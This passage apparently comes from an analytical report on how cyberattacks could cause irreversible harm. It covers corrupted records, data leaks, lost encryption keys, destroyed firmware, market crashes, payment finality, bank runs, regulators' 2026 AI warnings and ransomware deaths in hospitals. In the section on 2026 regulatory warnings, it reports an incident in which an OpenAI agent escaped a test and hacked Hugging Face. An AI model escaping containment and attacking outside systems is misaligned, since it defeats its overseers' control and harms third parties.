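Keeping one copy a year for several years would be cheap and solve part of the problem. The wholesaler could compare the old balances with the current ones and investigate any change that no sale or payment explains, rather than restore an old copy and lose the record of every sale since.

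Without an old copy, the wholesaler has to work from evidence outside the database. Suppose a customer owed £2,000 in the last audited accounts. Signed delivery notes show that it has since bought goods for £5,000, and bank statements show payments of £4,500, so it must now owe £2,500, even if the database has a different figure. To hide the change completely, the intruder would also have to alter the bank's records, the customer's own accounts and the wholesaler's paper records.

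This works because most business records have a counterpart. Each debt in one company's books should appear as a claim in another's. But the work is slow. At 15 minutes an account, checking 50,000 customers would take 12,500 hours, or about four months for 20 full-time staff. Customers who now appear to owe too little also don't have much incentive to help.

Other records cannot be checked against anything outside the database. A hospital that doubts its list of blood groups can test the patients again, but it cannot repeat a blood pressure reading from last March. If the only record of that reading is corrupted, the hospital may never find out what it was.

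Regular checks can catch corruption before the last clean copy expires. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and staff compare *k* random records a day with outside evidence, the chance that they find at least one false record within *n* days is

1 − (1 − *f*)^(*kn*).

Staff who check 20 records a day for 90 days have a more than 99.9% chance of finding a false one if one record in 200 is false, but only about a 2% chance if one in 100,000 is. An intruder who corrupts a large share of a company's records is therefore unlikely to go unnoticed for long if someone is checking. A few carefully chosen changes could easily go unnoticed, and they might still do a lot of damage once discovered, because people would wonder what else was false.

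Contrary evidence doesn't help if the people in charge trust the computer more. Between 1999 and 2015, British authorities prosecuted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, relying on accounting software called Horizon that showed money missing from their tills. The software was faulty by accident, not because of an attack, and many of the accused had said from the start that the figures were wrong.

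### Secrets, keys and firmware

Backups cannot undo the exposure of private data. The gang that attacked the British Library copied about 600 gigabytes, or nearly half a million documents, partly by searching file names for words such as "passport" and "confidential". When the Library would not pay, the gang put the files up for auction and then published them. The Library could warn the people affected and pay for credit monitoring, but it could not make the documents private again. It had prevented a worse leak by never storing card numbers and by encrypting its copy of the electoral roll, which seems not to have been exposed.

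In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The records could include people's debts, relatives, foreign contacts and psychiatric treatment. Unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can replace within days, a government employee's fingerprints and family ties cannot be changed.

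Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, had the records of about 33,000 patients stolen. In October 2020 an extortionist began publishing them, then emailed patients and demanded a few hundred euros from each. The company went bankrupt a few months later.

These are clear examples of irreversible loss, but they are not catastrophes by most of the earlier definitions. The Office of Personnel Management theft would have to cause an average of more than $4,600 of harm to each of the 21.5 million people affected to reach $100 billion. Leaks also rarely stop a service that people need to survive. They could lead to deaths more directly by identifying spies or informants, and the number of deaths would depend on what the thieves did with the names.

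An intact encrypted copy can be useless if its key is lost. A common type of encryption uses a 256-bit key, which has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. Stefan Thomas, a programmer in San Francisco, forgot the password to an encrypted drive holding the keys to 7,002 bitcoins. By early 2021 the bitcoins were worth more than $200 million, and he still could not spend them.

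A company that encrypts all its backups with one key can lose every copy by losing the key. Engineers sometimes destroy a key deliberately, because this erases a large disk much faster than overwriting it. An intruder who controls the keys could erase an entire data centre this way in seconds. Keeping spare keys offline in several places protects against this, although each spare is another key that a thief could steal.

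A machine with ruined firmware will not start, even though its data may be safe. Firmware is the software stored in a device's chips that controls how the device starts and runs. If an intruder overwrites it, the device may be unable to connect to the network and download a replacement. This still counts as purely digital harm because the hardware is undamaged and a technician with the right equipment can often rewrite the chip. For a cheap router, however, it is usually easier to send the customer a new one.

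In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat. Viasat said the modems were not permanently unusable, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements within about a month because that was quicker for many customers. In October 2023, malware disabled more than 600,000 routers at one American internet provider within three days. Researchers at Lumen, a telecommunications company, concluded that the provider had to replace them.

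How long this takes depends on how many spares exist. If *N* devices fail, the suppliers have *S* in stock and factories can make *P* more each month, the last customer waits about

(*N* − *S*) / *P* months.

Suppose suppliers have a million routers in stock and factories can make another 500,000 a month. If 600,000 routers failed, suppliers could replace them all from stock as fast as they could ship them. If 10 million failed, the last customer would wait 18 months. To do that much damage, an attacker would need firmware-destroying code that worked on each model, so the most likely targets would be a single manufacturer's products or a large internet provider that gives all its customers the same few models.

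## Failures of markets, payments and banks

Most money exists only as records on banks' computers. A bank balance is the amount a bank owes its customer, and a share is an entry in a register. An attacker can therefore take money or shares just by changing data, and changing the data again can sometimes return them to the victim. Whether this is possible depends on who controls the records, what the law allows and whether people still agree on what the records should contain.

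### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large companies, was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. By the usual estimate, American shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. The index finished the day about 3% down.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on this "flash crash" that September. They traced it to an investment firm that was selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, to protect itself against falling prices. The firm's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders,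 whose computers buy and resell within seconds. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few investors wanted to keep the contracts.

The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and buyers returned. Some individual shares fell much further because many trading firms had switched off their programs while they checked what was happening. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, which were placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. Sales at half the normal price fell short of that threshold, so those sellers got nothing back.

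Prices recovered because nothing had happened to the companies, so investors who noticed the low prices had good reason to buy. False news can delay the recovery, but only until someone checks it. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value, then regained it within minutes as people learned the report was false.

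A short-lived error can still ruin a firm that trades on it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of its eight servers. A new type of order activated an old program still on the eighth. Staff then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old program on those too. According to the SEC, Knight sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

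Knight lost more than $460 million. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved especially far, and Knight had to honour the rest. Investors rescued the company with $400 million, and it merged with a rival the following year. Other traders gained much of what Knight lost, so the economy as a whole lost far less than Knight.

A more serious crash would need many firms to sell at once and few to buy. Adrian (2026) warns in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that AI could lead firms to adopt synchronized trading strategies, which would make a crash like 2010's more likely. American exchanges have added safeguards since 2010. They pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast, and they halt the whole market when the S&P index falls by 7%. A pause gives buyers time to notice that a price is wrong,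 but it will not bring them back if the price has fallen for a good reason.

### Which transfers can be reversed

The exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because their rules allow it when a price is clearly wrong, but other kinds of transfer have different rules.

| Transfer | Who can reverse it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | the banks and the card network | the customer usually has a few months to complain |
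| Automated US bank payment, such as wages | the sender's bank, after an error | five banking days |
| Share trade | the exchange | the price must be clearly wrong |
| Large transfer between US banks | only the recipient, by sending it back | final once the receiving bank has the money |
| Cryptocurrency | the recipient, or the network's users acting together | users almost never agree to do it |

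Large transfers are final because the recipient may spend the money at once. Suppose Bank A sends $100 million to Bank B, which uses it to pay Bank C an hour later. If A could take the money back that evening, B might be unable to cover its own payment, and C could lose money too. Every bank would have to wait before spending the money it received. Settlement finality is the legal rule that, after a certain moment, nobody can undo a payment, even if the sender goes bankrupt. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, that moment comes when the Fed credits the receiving bank's account.

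Banks learned how much timing matters in 1974, when German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne. Its partners in currency trades had already paid it German marks but had not yet received the dollars it owed them.

The rule protects a payment made with stolen credentials as much as a genuine one. The victim can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money, or sue whoever has it, but by then the thief has usually had time to move it.

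In February 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to SWIFT, a network that carries payment instructions between banks. They asked the New York Fed, where Bangladesh kept some of its reserves, to send $951 million to accounts abroad. The 35 instructions went out on a Thursday evening, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, and malware kept the bank's printer from producing the usual confirmations. The New York Fed carried out five instructions, worth $101 million. It held back the rest, partly because the address of a bank branch in Manila contained the word "Jupiter", which was also a name on a sanctions list.

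A bank in the chain then noticed a spelling mistake in the name of a Sri Lankan charity, and $20 million was returned. The other $81 million reached Manila during a holiday weekend. By the time the bank there acted on the requests to stop payment, most of the money was on its way to casinos. Bangladesh had recovered about $15 million of the $81 million by the end of 2016.

Cryptocurrency has no central bank. Instead, thousands of computers share a record of who owns what. On 21 February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion worth of ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. They had tampered with a website that Bybit used to approve transfers, so Bybit's managers gave them control of the wallet that held the ether while believing they were approving a routine payment. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to cover the loss within about three days.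 No customer lost a deposit, although many rushed to withdraw theirs.

The users of Ethereum, the network that ether runs on, could have reversed the Bybit theft if enough of them had agreed to change the shared record. They did this in 2016, after someone took about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's own rules kept that thief from moving the ether for several weeks, which gave users time to debate a reversal. Bybit's thieves started moving theirs immediately, and a reversal would also have undone many later transactions by honest people. Some people still asked for one, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea.

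The Bybit theft is probably the largest digital theft ever, but it amounts to less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Theft also moves wealth to someone else without destroying it. An attacker who does not want the money can do more harm by making it impossible to spend. In June 2025 hackers took about $90 million from Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange, and sent it to addresses for which nobody has a key. The owners' loss is irreversible, though again small.

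### When a large bank cannot pay

Payments can also stop without theft. In November 1985 a software fault stopped the Bank of New York, which handled a large share of trading in US government bonds, from delivering bonds to buyers and collecting the money. The bank was still receiving bonds from sellers, and the payment system automatically took the price of each out of its account. By the evening of 21 November the bank was $22.6 billion short, and the New York Fed lent it the whole amount overnight.

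The loan was many times the bank's own capital, but the Fed took little risk because the bank could pledge bonds worth more than it borrowed. Staff fixed the software, delivered the bonds and repaid the loan the next day. At the Fed's lending rate of 7.5%, one night's interest was about $4.6 million ($22.6 billion × 0.075 / 365).

Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Lee (2022) used real records of payments between banks to simulate a day on which an attack stopped one of the five most active American banks from sending payments. In their model, the attacked bank still receives money and the other banks keep paying it as usual, so it accumulates money that they need. On average, banks holding 38% of the network's assets, not counting the attacked bank's, ended the day unusually short of money as a result.

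The disruption was much greater when Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that worried banks would hold on to their money. Banks then failed to make payments worth more than 2.5 times daily US GDP. The comparison with GDP overstates the damage, because Fedwire carries dozens of times daily GDP on a normal day and a late payment is not lost output.

Real banks would probably notice the problem and stop paying the attacked bank, and the Fed could lend to banks that ran short. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) points out that simulations of this kind depend on assumptions about banks' reactions and omit their contingency plans. The paper studies a real attack instead.

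### A real attack on a bank service provider

The victim was a company that connected more than 50 American banks and credit unions to Fedwire. When it discovered the attack, it took its computers offline, and its customers could no longer send payments in the usual way. Kotidis and Schreft, who worked at the Federal Reserve, had access to confidential records of every payment on the condition that they not reveal the company's name, the date or how many days the attack lasted. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check their results.

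The banks could not switch to another provider because the systems were incompatible and paying for two would have cost too much. But they could enter payments on a Fedwire website or read them out over the telephone, usually no more than three per call. Staff needed advance authorization and the right passwords, and some banks were slow to start. On a normal day, 93% of the affected banks sent at least one payment. On the first day of the attack, only 74% did, and more than 6% did not send another payment until the attack ended.

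Once the banks had a working method, they sent their largest payments first, which kept more money moving through the system. The Fed also kept Fedwire open into the evening, raising the value of the affected banks' first-day payments by about 6 percentage points.

Kotidis and Schreft compared these banks with others that did not use the provider. They estimated that on the first day the affected banks sent 33% fewer payments than they otherwise would have, and 46% less by value. These banks normally accounted for 0.7% of the value of all Fedwire payments, so the attack disrupted 0.32% of the total (46% of 0.7%). If none of them had found another way to pay, it would have disrupted the full 0.7%. On this basis, contingency plans reduced the disruption by more than half.

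The contingency plans may have helped less than that. The affected banks' payments fell by 72% in value and 81% in number compared with a week earlier. The smaller figures of 46% and 33% come from a statistical model that uses logarithms to average the changes across pairs of banks. Zero has no logarithm, so pairs that exchanged nothing that day may have dropped out of the average. If 72% is the better figure, the attack disrupted about 0.5% of Fedwire payments, and the plans prevented only 28% of the possible disruption.

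#### How the shortage spread

Banks that did not use the provider were affected too, because they rely on incoming payments to make their own. Banks that normally received money from the provider's customers got an average of 15% of their incoming payments from those customers. Kotidis and Schreft's estimates imply that a bank at that average received roughly 10% less than usual on the first day.

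Larger banks mostly covered the shortfall by borrowing from other institutions, and the very largest used their reserves. Some small banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to sound banks that are short of cash. Kotidis and Schreft describe the shortfall as material because borrowing costs money. But the effect on discount window borrowing was tiny. For a small bank with average exposure that did not already borrow in the market, the chance of using the window rose by less than half a percentage point on the first day.

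The shortage then mostly died out. The banks that had received less money delayed some of their own payments until the evening but did not cut them by a statistically significant amount. On the last day of the attack, the provider restored service to a sizable group of customers, which reduced that day's disruption by 62%.

The attack missed the biggest American banks, which connect to Fedwire directly. Ten banks send 60% of Fedwire payments. If a similar attack had cut their payments by 72%, about 43% of the value on Fedwire would have stopped. A telephone line that takes three payments per call would be almost useless to those banks. The study is good evidence that the system can handle the loss of a medium-sized provider, but little evidence of how it would handle an attack on several of the largest banks at once.

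Ireland had a much longer interruption in 1970, when a labour dispute closed most of its banks from May to November. People kept writing cheques that no bank could process, and shops and pubs accepted them and passed them on. The economy kept going, partly because publicans and shopkeepers knew their customers well enough to judge who would pay, which would be harder for a large online shop today. The Irish also had cash, and people expected the banks to reopen with their records intact.

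### 2008 as a test of scale

No payment failure has cost anywhere near $1 trillion, although Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has modelled an attack on payments that would cost several trillion. The 2008 financial crisis cost trillions but destroyed no factories, roads or power stations, so a disaster can meet the money thresholds for catastrophe without starting with physical destruction.

Estimates of the cost differ mainly because economists disagree about how much of the lost output was permanent. In a recession that an economy fully makes up for, output returns to its old path after a few years and the loss stops growing. If output stays below that path forever, the loss never stops. Suppose output is a fraction *x* lower in every future year, output grows at a rate *g*, and economists discount future losses at a higher rate *r*. The total loss today, measured in years of output,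 is then

*x* / (*r* − *g*).

If output is 7% lower and *r* − *g* is 5%, the loss is 1.4 years of output, or about $20 trillion for the United States of 2007. If *r* − *g* is 2%, the loss is 3.5 years of output, or about $50 trillion. The choice of *r* − *g* can therefore change the estimated loss by about $30 trillion for the same fall in output.

In 2013 Tyler Atkinson, David Luttrell and Harvey Rosenblum of the Dallas Fed estimated that the 2007–09 financial crisis had cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion in output. Regis Barnichon, Christian Matthes and Alexander Ziegenbein concluded in 2018 that it had left American output permanently about 7% lower, a loss of about $70,000 in lifetime income per person. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England suggested in 2010 that the worldwide cost could be between $60 trillion and $200 trillion if much of the loss proved permanent.

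Other economists attribute much less of the lost output to the crisis. John Fernald, Robert Hall, James Stock and Mark Watson argued in 2017 that American output grew slowly after 2009 mainly because productivity was growing more slowly and a smaller share of adults was working or looking for work. They found that both changes had begun before the crisis. If they are right, much of the gap between actual output and its old trend would have appeared without the crisis. The recession itself still cost trillions of dollars, which exceeds OpenAI's hundreds of billions. The dispute affects only whether the cost of 2008 exceeds Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion.

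#### Why a stopped payment system is different

In 2008 many banks faced insolvency, which is when a bank's debts exceed its assets. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debts has $8 billion of capital. If its assets lose 10% of their value, it is $2 billion short of covering its debts, and repairing its computers won't replace that money. American house prices fell by more than a quarter, and in 2009 the IMF estimated that banks and other institutions worldwide would lose about $4 trillion on loans and investments. Many of the losses were real, although panic made the crisis much worse.

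A bank that cannot send payments may still be solvent. The Bank of New York already had the bonds and needed only an overnight loan to keep going until it could deliver them. A digital attack that only stops payments should therefore cost much less than the 2008 financial crisis, provided banks can borrow until they repair their systems.

If they cannot borrow, a temporary problem can make a bank insolvent. Suppose customers withdraw a fraction *w* of the bank's assets, and the bank has to raise the money by selling assets at a discount *d*. As a fraction of its assets, it loses

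*wd* / (1 − *d*).

If customers withdraw an amount equal to 30% of a bank's assets, and the bank sells assets at a 10% discount to pay them, it loses 3.3% of its assets. A bank with capital equal to 8% of its assets would survive that. At a 25% discount, it would lose 10% and fail. The discount is larger when many banks have to sell at once, so an attack on dozens of banks at the same time could be much more dangerous than separate attacks on each.

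Withdrawals can also be very fast. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. That bank had made real losses on its bonds, but after a cyberattack, customers might withdraw their money from a sound bank because they could not tell whether it was sound.

### Lending, closures, guarantees and vaults

Central banks can stop this process by lending to solvent banks, so that those banks do not have to sell assets at a discount. A central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged communications at several New York banks, the Fed's discount-window lending rose to about $45 billion in a day. But a central bank normally lends against collateral, so it needs to know what the borrower owns, and the borrower needs working systems to receive the money and pass it on.

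Authorities can also close markets or banks to give people time to work out what has happened. American stock exchanges stayed shut for four trading days after the September 11 attacks. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for about a week. Inspectors then let the sound ones reopen, and many Americans redeposited the cash they had withdrawn. A closure becomes harder to bear as households run out of money for food, so banks try to keep at least cash machines and cards working.

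Deposit guarantees give most customers less reason to run. The United States insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and the European Union up to €100,000. The US guarantee did little to stop the run on Silicon Valley Bank, because more than 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

The American financial industry created Sheltered Harbor in 2015 to protect account records. Each night a participating bank converts its customers' account data to a standard format, encrypts it and puts a copy in a vault that is separate from its network and that nobody can alter. If the bank's own systems fail, another institution can load the copy and let customers see their balances and withdraw money. The copy can be up to a day old and, like any other backup, it preserves any false balances already in the bank's records.

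#### When nobody agrees who owns what

All these remedies work least well when people no longer trust the records. A central bank cannot safely lend against bonds if several customers claim them. A deposit insurer normally relies on the failed bank's records to decide whom to pay. If those records are unreliable, the insurer may not be able to tell whether a customer covered by a $250,000 guarantee had $2,000 or $200,000.

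Some evidence of payments would survive outside the bank. A payment from one bank to another leaves records at both, and usually at a central bank or clearing house too. A payment between two customers of the same bank may be recorded only in that bank's systems and in any statements or receipts the customers have kept.

Settlement finality makes the problem worse. Suppose an intruder adds $10 billion to accounts at a bank with $8 billion of capital, and the account holders send the money to other banks before anyone notices. The bank can correct its own ledger but cannot reverse the payments, so it has to recover the money from the account holders. If it gets back less than $2 billion, it is insolvent. An attack on data can therefore cause a crisis that lending alone cannot fix, although the attacker would have to get past banks' checks on unusually large payments.

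Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of the worst emergencies it plans for, includes an attack that overwrites data at the centre of the financial system. In this scenario, restoration takes years and people who doubt their balances rush to withdraw their money, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI-driven cyber threats put financial stability under pressure* reports a similar warning from Christodoulos Patsalides, the governor of Cyprus's central bank, that an attack could destroy confidence, particularly if it raised doubts about data integrity. There is no public record of an attack doing this to a large country's banks.

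A government could still declare the last trusted balances binding, reopen the banks and settle disputes over later transactions in the following months. Some people would lose money unfairly, and the state would probably have to compensate many of them. If the last trusted balances were from the night before, this would be expensive but manageable. If they were six months old, many would differ greatly from what people now owned, and the decree might anger people as much as the attack did.

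### What regulators warned of in 2026

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers about AI as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries. According to the FSB's summary of the letter (FSB 2026), the most advanced AI may be able to change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the market. Bailey called this the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to Martin. He asked banks to prepare for attacks on several firms at once or on a supplier they share, and to be able to restore their systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines with nothing installed.

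Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* that the letter cited the July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The incident is evidence of what AI agents can do, but Hugging Face is not a bank and payments were not disrupted. Martin also notes that software companies were publishing more fixes for security flaws, but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

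The International Monetary Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published in May, similarly warns that AI models can make it much faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws in software that many banks share. Extreme losses could then leave banks short of funding, or even insolvent. The IMF says banks still have some protection because the most capable models are not widely available and banks' specialized software is harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. But it expects both protections to weaken quickly.

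In a longer IMF study, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) add that attack and defence may become too fast for people to follow. There is some evidence that attackers are getting faster. Patsalides cited IMF research showing that in more than 70% of recorded cases, up from 31% in 2021, attackers used a software flaw before its maker had enough time to fix it. These figures do not measure how much damage the attackers did.

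In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, called AI-related cyber risk a source of systemic risk. Its scenarios range from a slow loss of confidence in smaller banks to coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*. The scenarios are not estimates of likelihood.

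The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns of rising cyber threats and heavy dependence on a few outside providers, but describes banks as "strongly positioned to absorb shocks" because they have ample capital and liquidity. Capital and liquidity can help banks withstand losses and delays, but they cannot restore a corrupted ledger.

CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports ECB figures showing that malicious acts accounted for a small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between January 2025 and September 2026, and that most had little impact. About a fifth of incidents started at outside providers. The ECB still wants banks to tell customers to keep enough cash in case an attack affects their bank. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity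 threats* describes an earlier report in which three EU supervisors also found relatively few cybersecurity incidents and took this as a sign that defences were working.

In its latest annual review, the ECB found cyber or IT weaknesses at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The scores are more worrying than the 92%, because inspectors will find some weakness at almost any bank.

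EU financial firms reported nearly 5,500 serious IT incidents of all kinds in the same 21 months, over 4,000 of them at banks, according to Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026). None caused a financial crisis, but 21 months is too short to rule out even quite frequent crises. If they happened at random once every two years on average, there would still be a 42% chance of seeing none in that time (e^(−1.75/2)). The number of incidents matters less than the length of the period, because one coordinated attack could do more damage than thousands of ordinary faults. Most of the record also dates from before the models that worry regulators were available.

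## Deaths linked to digital outages

Digital outages can lead to deaths when they stop hospital systems. Staff use computers to check allergies, order blood tests and watch patients' heart rhythms from another room. A bank that misses a day of payments can usually make them the next morning, but a patient who needs an urgent scan may die before the systems are restored.

Deaths linked to digital outages are hard to count because very sick patients often die even when hospital systems are working, and death certificates rarely record delays in care such as a late scan. Researchers cannot attack hospitals as an experiment, so they compare attacked hospitals with similar ones that were not attacked, much as Crosignani and colleagues did for customers of firms hit by NotPetya.

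### Ransomware in American hospitals

The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a list of ransomware attacks to billing records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

The number of hospital patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the draft, 26% fewer patients arrived by ambulance, and Medicare revenue from outpatient scans fell by 44%. Admissions fell only among patients who needed care at short notice.

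Neprash and colleagues tested whether attacks killed people by studying patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began. A hospital under attack can turn away ambulances, which changes the mix of patients it treats, but the attack could not have affected which of these earlier patients it admitted. The researchers compared their death rate with that of patients who had left or died in the five weeks before the attack, then made the same comparison for the same dates at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state. The estimated effect is the first difference in death rates minus the second.

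By this measure, the attack raised a patient's chance of dying in the hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from an average of 3.7% (Neprash and colleagues). The standard error is 0.44 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Using hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group gave an estimate of 1.40 points. Adjusting for patients' age, sex, race and chronic illnesses also hardly changed the estimate.

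The 34% to 38% rise reported in the abstract is somewhat misleading because it divides this increase by the average death rate in the whole sample. Patients who are in a hospital on any given day are sicker than average, because people with minor problems go home quickly. Even where there was no attack, their unadjusted death rate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher. Compared with these patients' normal risk, the increase was closer to 20–25%.

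The draft gave a lower estimate of 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.07). It used a broader comparison group, while the final version uses hospitals matched to the attacked ones. This difference may explain much of the change, so the result may depend heavily on the choice of comparison group.

A more serious problem is that McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Their definition of this measure seems to include patients who died in the hospital. If so, some of the extra hospital deaths may have been patients who would otherwise have died at home or in a hospice a few weeks later. An attack that delays discharges could raise hospital deaths in this way without killing anyone. The 30-day estimate may also be too imprecise to show a one-point rise.

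In 2023 the three researchers estimated that the attacks of 2016 to 2021 had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients. These figures match the draft's estimates of 0.77 and 1.2 percentage points if about 5,500 Medicare patients were in the hospitals when the attacks began (42 / 0.0077). The final estimates would then imply about 70 to 77 deaths, or roughly one per attack. These counts leave out patients with other insurance and those who arrived after an attack started.

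### What happened at nearby hospitals

When an attacked hospital turns away ambulances, its patients go elsewhere, so a study of that hospital alone could miss some of the deaths. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego County for about four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that the malware had not infected.

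Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35% compared with the four weeks before. The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left before seeing a clinician more than doubled, from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but stroke patients did not wait longer for scans. The attack probably did not cause all of the extra crowding, since daily visits were still about 10% above their earlier level in the month after the attack.

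Dameff and colleagues did not report deaths, but a 2024 study by Pham and colleagues did, looking at cardiac arrests at hospitals near an attacked health system. Among patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached the hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it. The drop is alarming, but it is based on only a few dozen patients. Normally, only about one in ten American patients recovers that well, so the 40% was unusually high and part of the fall was probably due to chance.

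Short delays in emergency care plausibly kill people. gulfnewsblog's *The pandemic revealed the health risks of hospital ransomware attacks* (2021) describes how experts who lacked good data on cyberattacks pointed instead to marathons, which close roads and slow ambulances. A 2017 study found that people who had heart attacks on the day of a marathon were more likely to die within a month.

Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. But the estimate for the nearest hospitals is so imprecise that an increase of 0.9 points would also fit the data. Cardiac arrests are a small share of all admissions, so even a large effect on those patients could be undetectable in the average.

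### WannaCry and the NHS

WannaCry infected 34 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected trusts admitted 6% fewer patients in the week of the attack and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. It found no difference in deaths in emergency departments.

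This is limited evidence of safety, because the data cannot rule out an increase of about a third in emergency department deaths, which is as large as the American headline figure. An average trust had only 0.3 deaths a day in its emergency department, and the confidence interval for the effect of the attack runs from −0.1 to 0.1 deaths a day. The study's totals imply that about 28 infected trusts had emergency departments, and 0.1 extra deaths a day at each would be about 20 in a week.

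The count of emergency department deaths also excludes patients who died on a ward or were harmed later by a delay. NHS England recorded at least 139 cancelled urgent appointments for possible cancer. If a late diagnosis shortened any of those patients' lives, they would have died months or years after the week Ghafur and colleagues studied.

*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports, by contrast, that trusts affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017 than other trusts. But if the index averages 100, as such indexes usually do, WannaCry can't have caused the difference. An extra 7% of a year's deaths is about 26 days' worth. If they had all occurred in one week, deaths at the affected trusts would have risen to nearly five times the normal number, which hospitals would have noticed. More likely, these trusts already differed from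 the others in ways the study did not measure.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies but could not combine them into a single estimate, because some counted cancelled appointments, others measured survival and others collected staff accounts. The two groups it identified as being at particular risk were patients who can be harmed by a delay of minutes, such as those with strokes or major injuries, and patients who depend on digital equipment and can deteriorate quickly, such as cancer patients who need radiotherapy machines.

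### Individual deaths

It is harder to establish that a cyberattack caused a particular death than to estimate how many deaths it caused overall. If 4 in 100 patients normally die and an attack raises this to 5, the attack has killed one person, but investigators may be unable to tell which of the five would have lived. Official findings will therefore tend to undercount deaths from cyberattacks, while news reports may overcount them by blaming the attack for any death that follows it.

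The best-known case is an example of overcounting. In September 2020, ransomware disabled much of the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with a damaged aorta to another city instead, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. Newspapers around the world reported her death as the first caused by ransomware. Prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but concluded two months later that the delay had not caused her death, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. Straw and colleagues still mention only the news reports in their introduction.

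They also mention an American lawsuit over a baby's death, which the parties settled. A settlement is not a finding on the cause.

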